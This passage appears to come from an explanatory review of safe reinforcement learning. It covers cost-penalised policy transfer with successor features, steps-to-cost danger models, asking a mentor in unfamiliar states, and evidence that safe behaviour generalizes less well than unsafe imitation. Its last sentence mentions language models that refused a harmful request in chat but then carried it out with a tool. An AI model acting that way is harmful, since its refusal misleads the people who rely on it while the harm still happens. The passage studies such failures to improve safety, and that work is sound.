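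The same limit applies to some combinations of features the robot does have. Perhaps wet floor matters only near people, because the robot could slide into them. The owner wants a cost of 0 when just one feature is present and 1 when both are. The first condition requires both weights to be 0, and the second requires them to add up to 1. No weights satisfy both, but a third feature for "wet floor near a person" would fix this.

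The successor features also depend on how the environment responds to actions. If the owner polishes the floor and the robot starts to slide, the old totals are wrong even though the features still describe every danger correctly.

### Old policies under a price for cost

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, used this calculation to transfer several policies at once. For each possible action, their agent checks what every old policy would achieve in the new task. It then takes the action with the best result after paying a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost:

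$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \bigl[\,Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here $Q_r^{\pi_i}$ is the expected reward of old policy $i$ in the new task, and the agent calculates it from successor features too. Feng and colleagues write safety as a score to keep above a threshold, which is equivalent. The penalty weight plays the same role as the multiplier in the hallway experiments. If the direct route earned 10 points and the long route 8, the robot under the last constraint in the table would choose the long route at any weight above about 0.29.

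The agent estimates the penalty without training on the new task. It finds the old policy that does best under the current penalty, adjusts the penalty according to whether that policy stays within the limit, and repeats.

Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The bound grows with the difference between the new task's reward and safety weights and those of the closest old task, and with errors in the estimated penalty weight and values. It multiplies these terms by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 for the discount of 0.99 in one of their experiments, so the guarantee can be very loose. It also covers reward and the safety penalty together, so extra reward could hide a safety violation.

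Feng and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four rooms, a simulated arm with two joints and a Safety Gym robot. In the grid, the agent faced 128 tasks in a row, each with new values for the objects it could collect. The method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods they compared. Two constrained algorithms that learned each task without transfer did not converge in the time allowed. Estimating the weight on the safety constraint also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Random exploration caused most of the remaining failures in the grid. When they switched it off after 64 tasks, the agent had almost no more failures.

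The experiments are good evidence that a robot can reuse policies safely when its rewards change. They are weaker evidence about new dangers, because the method assumes that the physics stays the same, and the unsafe regions for the arm and the Safety Gym robot stayed in the same places. The tasks also differed in their reward weights but not in the kind of harm to avoid, so they did not test whether the method can quickly evaluate a new constraint. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on useful features, which the agent has to learn or somebody has to provide.

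### How many steps from harm

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* augments the agent's state with a description of danger that could mean the same thing in every task. The *steps-to-cost model*, a network, produces this description by estimating how many steps the agent is from an unsafe state.

The model learns from labels that the agent can compute by itself after each episode. If the robot hits a shelf at the fourth step, the three states before the collision receive the labels 3, 2 and 1. If nothing goes wrong, every state receives the highest label, which was 80 in the Safety Gym experiments. The model outputs a probability $p_t(s)$ for each number of steps $t$, and training reduces the loss

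$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p_{\delta(s)}(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the label of state $s$. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. To keep the output short, the method groups the steps in fours. It then adds the resulting probabilities to the state that the policy receives, and the policy decides what to do with them.

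In a small test on four versions of Island Navigation, the game with water to avoid, an agent that received its exact distance from the nearest water learned to reach the goal. An agent that was not given this distance came to rate almost every state as bad and moved back and forth near its starting point. Both agents could see the whole island, so the second had the same information in a less convenient form.

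The experimenters then tested transfer from the Safety Gym button task to the goal task. The two tasks contain different objects, so Safety Gym's separate lidar readings for each kind of object would not fit a single network. The experimenters therefore built a shared representation before the transfer began, merging the readings into one set that gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and a label for what it is.

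An agent with a new policy and the old steps-to-cost model, kept frozen, learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than an agent without such a model. An agent whose model was trained from scratch on the goal task eventually outperformed the one with the frozen model, probably because the two tasks place their hazards differently. Fine-tuning the old model removed most of this disadvantage and still brought the cost down sooner than training from scratch. When the policy transferred as well, the fine-tuned model again gave the best results. The frozen model also helped under cost limits other than the one it had trained with, which makes sense because the distance to a hazard doesn't depend on the limit.

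These results support the argument, but the transfer was fairly easy. The button task has hazardous patches of floor, moving obstacles and wrong buttons, while the costs in the goal task come only from patches of floor. The old model had therefore already been trained on the danger it needed to recognise. A transfer in the other direction would have been more informative, because the model would not have learned that a moving obstacle or a wrong button is harmful.

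A policy can keep using the model's output in new tasks because "three steps from harm" means the same thing in any task. But the model still has to recognise each hazard from sensor readings, which are not general in this way. If its training data included no nail guns, it may predict that a robot near one is far from any harm.

Within the goal task, the steps-to-cost model, which describes danger explicitly, helped most when the agent had to extract the hazards from a picture. It raised a constrained agent's average reward from 6.45 to 11.63 with lidar, from 3.78 to 9.44 with depth images and from 2.54 to 8.13 with colour images. Calculated from the printed averages, the cost per step fell by about 7% with lidar and 15% with colour images, although the paper reports larger reductions.

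The description has limits too. The model rates a robot as safe at the start of a long one-way track to a cliff, because the cliff is more steps away than the model covers. The model also doesn't distinguish a scratch from a serious injury.

### Caution towards anything unfamiliar

The argument's requirement may be too strong, because some agents can avoid harm without recognising particular dangers. An agent with a side-effect penalty doesn't need a concept of a vase. It has only the weaker requirement that its representation change when the vase breaks, since otherwise the penalty stays at zero. In SafeLife, summarising the whole scene in a single number was enough to reduce the damage.

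Another option is to ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that no agent can solve alone. The agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It has no experience that distinguishes them, and it can't undo its first choice.

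Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action. If the distance to that state is small enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks for help, copies the mentor and stores the new example.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The proof depends on an assumption they call *local generalization*:

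$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in state $s$, $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in $s$, and $L$ is a constant. The assumption is that the mentor's action in a similar state $s'$ is nearly as safe in $s$ as $\pi^m(s)$. If $L$ is 0.5 and the states are 0.1 apart, using $\pi^m(s')$ in $s$ instead of $\pi^m(s)$ changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

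Whether local generalization holds depends on how the agent encodes its situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that used only size would wrongly treat them as nearly the same, while a better one would place them far apart. They add that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in their setting, even with a mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn.

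Asking for help therefore also depends on representation, though less heavily, because the agent only has to measure how far a new state is from familiar ones, without identifying what is dangerous about it. The problem with the ovens remains. If the robot has learned to wipe cold ovens, a hot one is at distance zero from them in its depth images, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

The size of the representation affects how often the agent has to ask. If the state is encoded as $n$ numbers, the bound on questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 if $n$ is 10. A compact representation that keeps what matters for safety would let the agent be cautious in this way with far fewer questions.

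*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) tested a related idea with images of handwritten digits. The agent could name a digit or ask for help, which earned a small fixed reward. The most cautious version judged its options by the least favourable of 20 sampled possibilities. With one training method, it asked for help on 2% of digits, 89% of pictures of clothing and 68% of letters. The unfamiliar letters it did not ask about usually resembled familiar digits, as "o" resembles 0 and "s" resembles 5. With the other training method, the same version asked for help on only 29% of clothing and 6% of letters, so the caution was not very robust.

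A person still has to supply what the agent lacks. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) reduces how much they must supply by giving novelty a negative value, so the agent avoids unfamiliar situations by default. Its mentors need to know one safe action but don't have to recognise every catastrophic one. The warehouse robot could work this way on its first day at the bench, but almost everything would be unfamiliar, so somebody would have to stand beside it for much of the day.

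A robot can therefore avoid harm without a general representation. But it needs one to recognise an old danger in a new place and keep working without a person's help, which is the more useful result its owner hopes for.

### When the agent has the information it needs

If a representation counts as general only when the old rule gives the right answers with it, then a general representation is sufficient for transfer by definition. Every failed transfer would show that the representation was not general, so no experiment could count against the claim. A fairer test is to confirm first that an agent's representation contains the relevant facts, and then check whether the agent stays safe.

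*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It adapts a puzzle about the invented word "grue", which means green up to some date and blue afterwards. Given any condition that holds throughout training but not in deployment, the paper defines "saferous" behaviour as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe example in the training data is also saferous, so the data fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well.

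For the warehouse robot, the condition could be the marked lane. A year of experience in the aisles fits "avoid people" and "avoid people where there are lane markings" equally well. The robot can learn the second rule only if its representation includes lane markings, so adding information may make transfer worse unless the robot also learns what to ignore. Varied jobs help, because the second rule no longer fits if the robot has to avoid people in even one job without lane markings. But more jobs in the same building can't rule out a condition that holds in all of them, such as being indoors.

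Slutzky and colleagues tested agents that had enough information. Their simulated quadcopter received its exact position, tilt and speed. In one variant, it had to avoid forbidden regions that stayed in place while the destination changed, so its position was enough to determine whether it was in one. They also trained a small language model to work in customer-management software by imitating a larger model. The table shows how far each trained agent's actions were from its teacher's, using different units for the two agents.

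| Agent | Teacher | Error, familiar tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | Follows safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On new tasks, the language model copied the unsafe teacher almost as well as before, but its error in copying the safe teacher rose by more than half. An agent can therefore have the relevant facts and still extend safe behaviour to new tasks less well than unsafe behaviour. These errors measure imitation, not how many accidents either agent would cause.

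A likely reason is that safe behaviour can change more abruptly with the task than unsafe behaviour. Two destinations a metre apart may require routes on opposite sides of a forbidden region, even though the direct routes to them are almost the same. Slutzky and colleagues prove a lower bound on this difference for simple control problems. In one dimension, with the other constants set to 1, the largest change in the best safe controller per unit change in the task is at least $1/(6a)$ times that for an unsafe one, where $a$ is the share of the state that persists from one step to the next. This factor is 1.67 when $a$ is 0.1 but only 0.83 when $a$ is 0.2, at which point the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In their simulations, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

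They suggest learning to represent the task and the safety requirements in a way that simplifies the relationship between them. This would extend the original argument, which considers only how the agent describes its surroundings. A quadcopter with a perfect description of its position still has to work out what each forbidden region means for each destination.

The models that refused a request in chat but then carried it out with a tool had a different problem. They detected the harm in chat but did not reliably respond to it when using tools.
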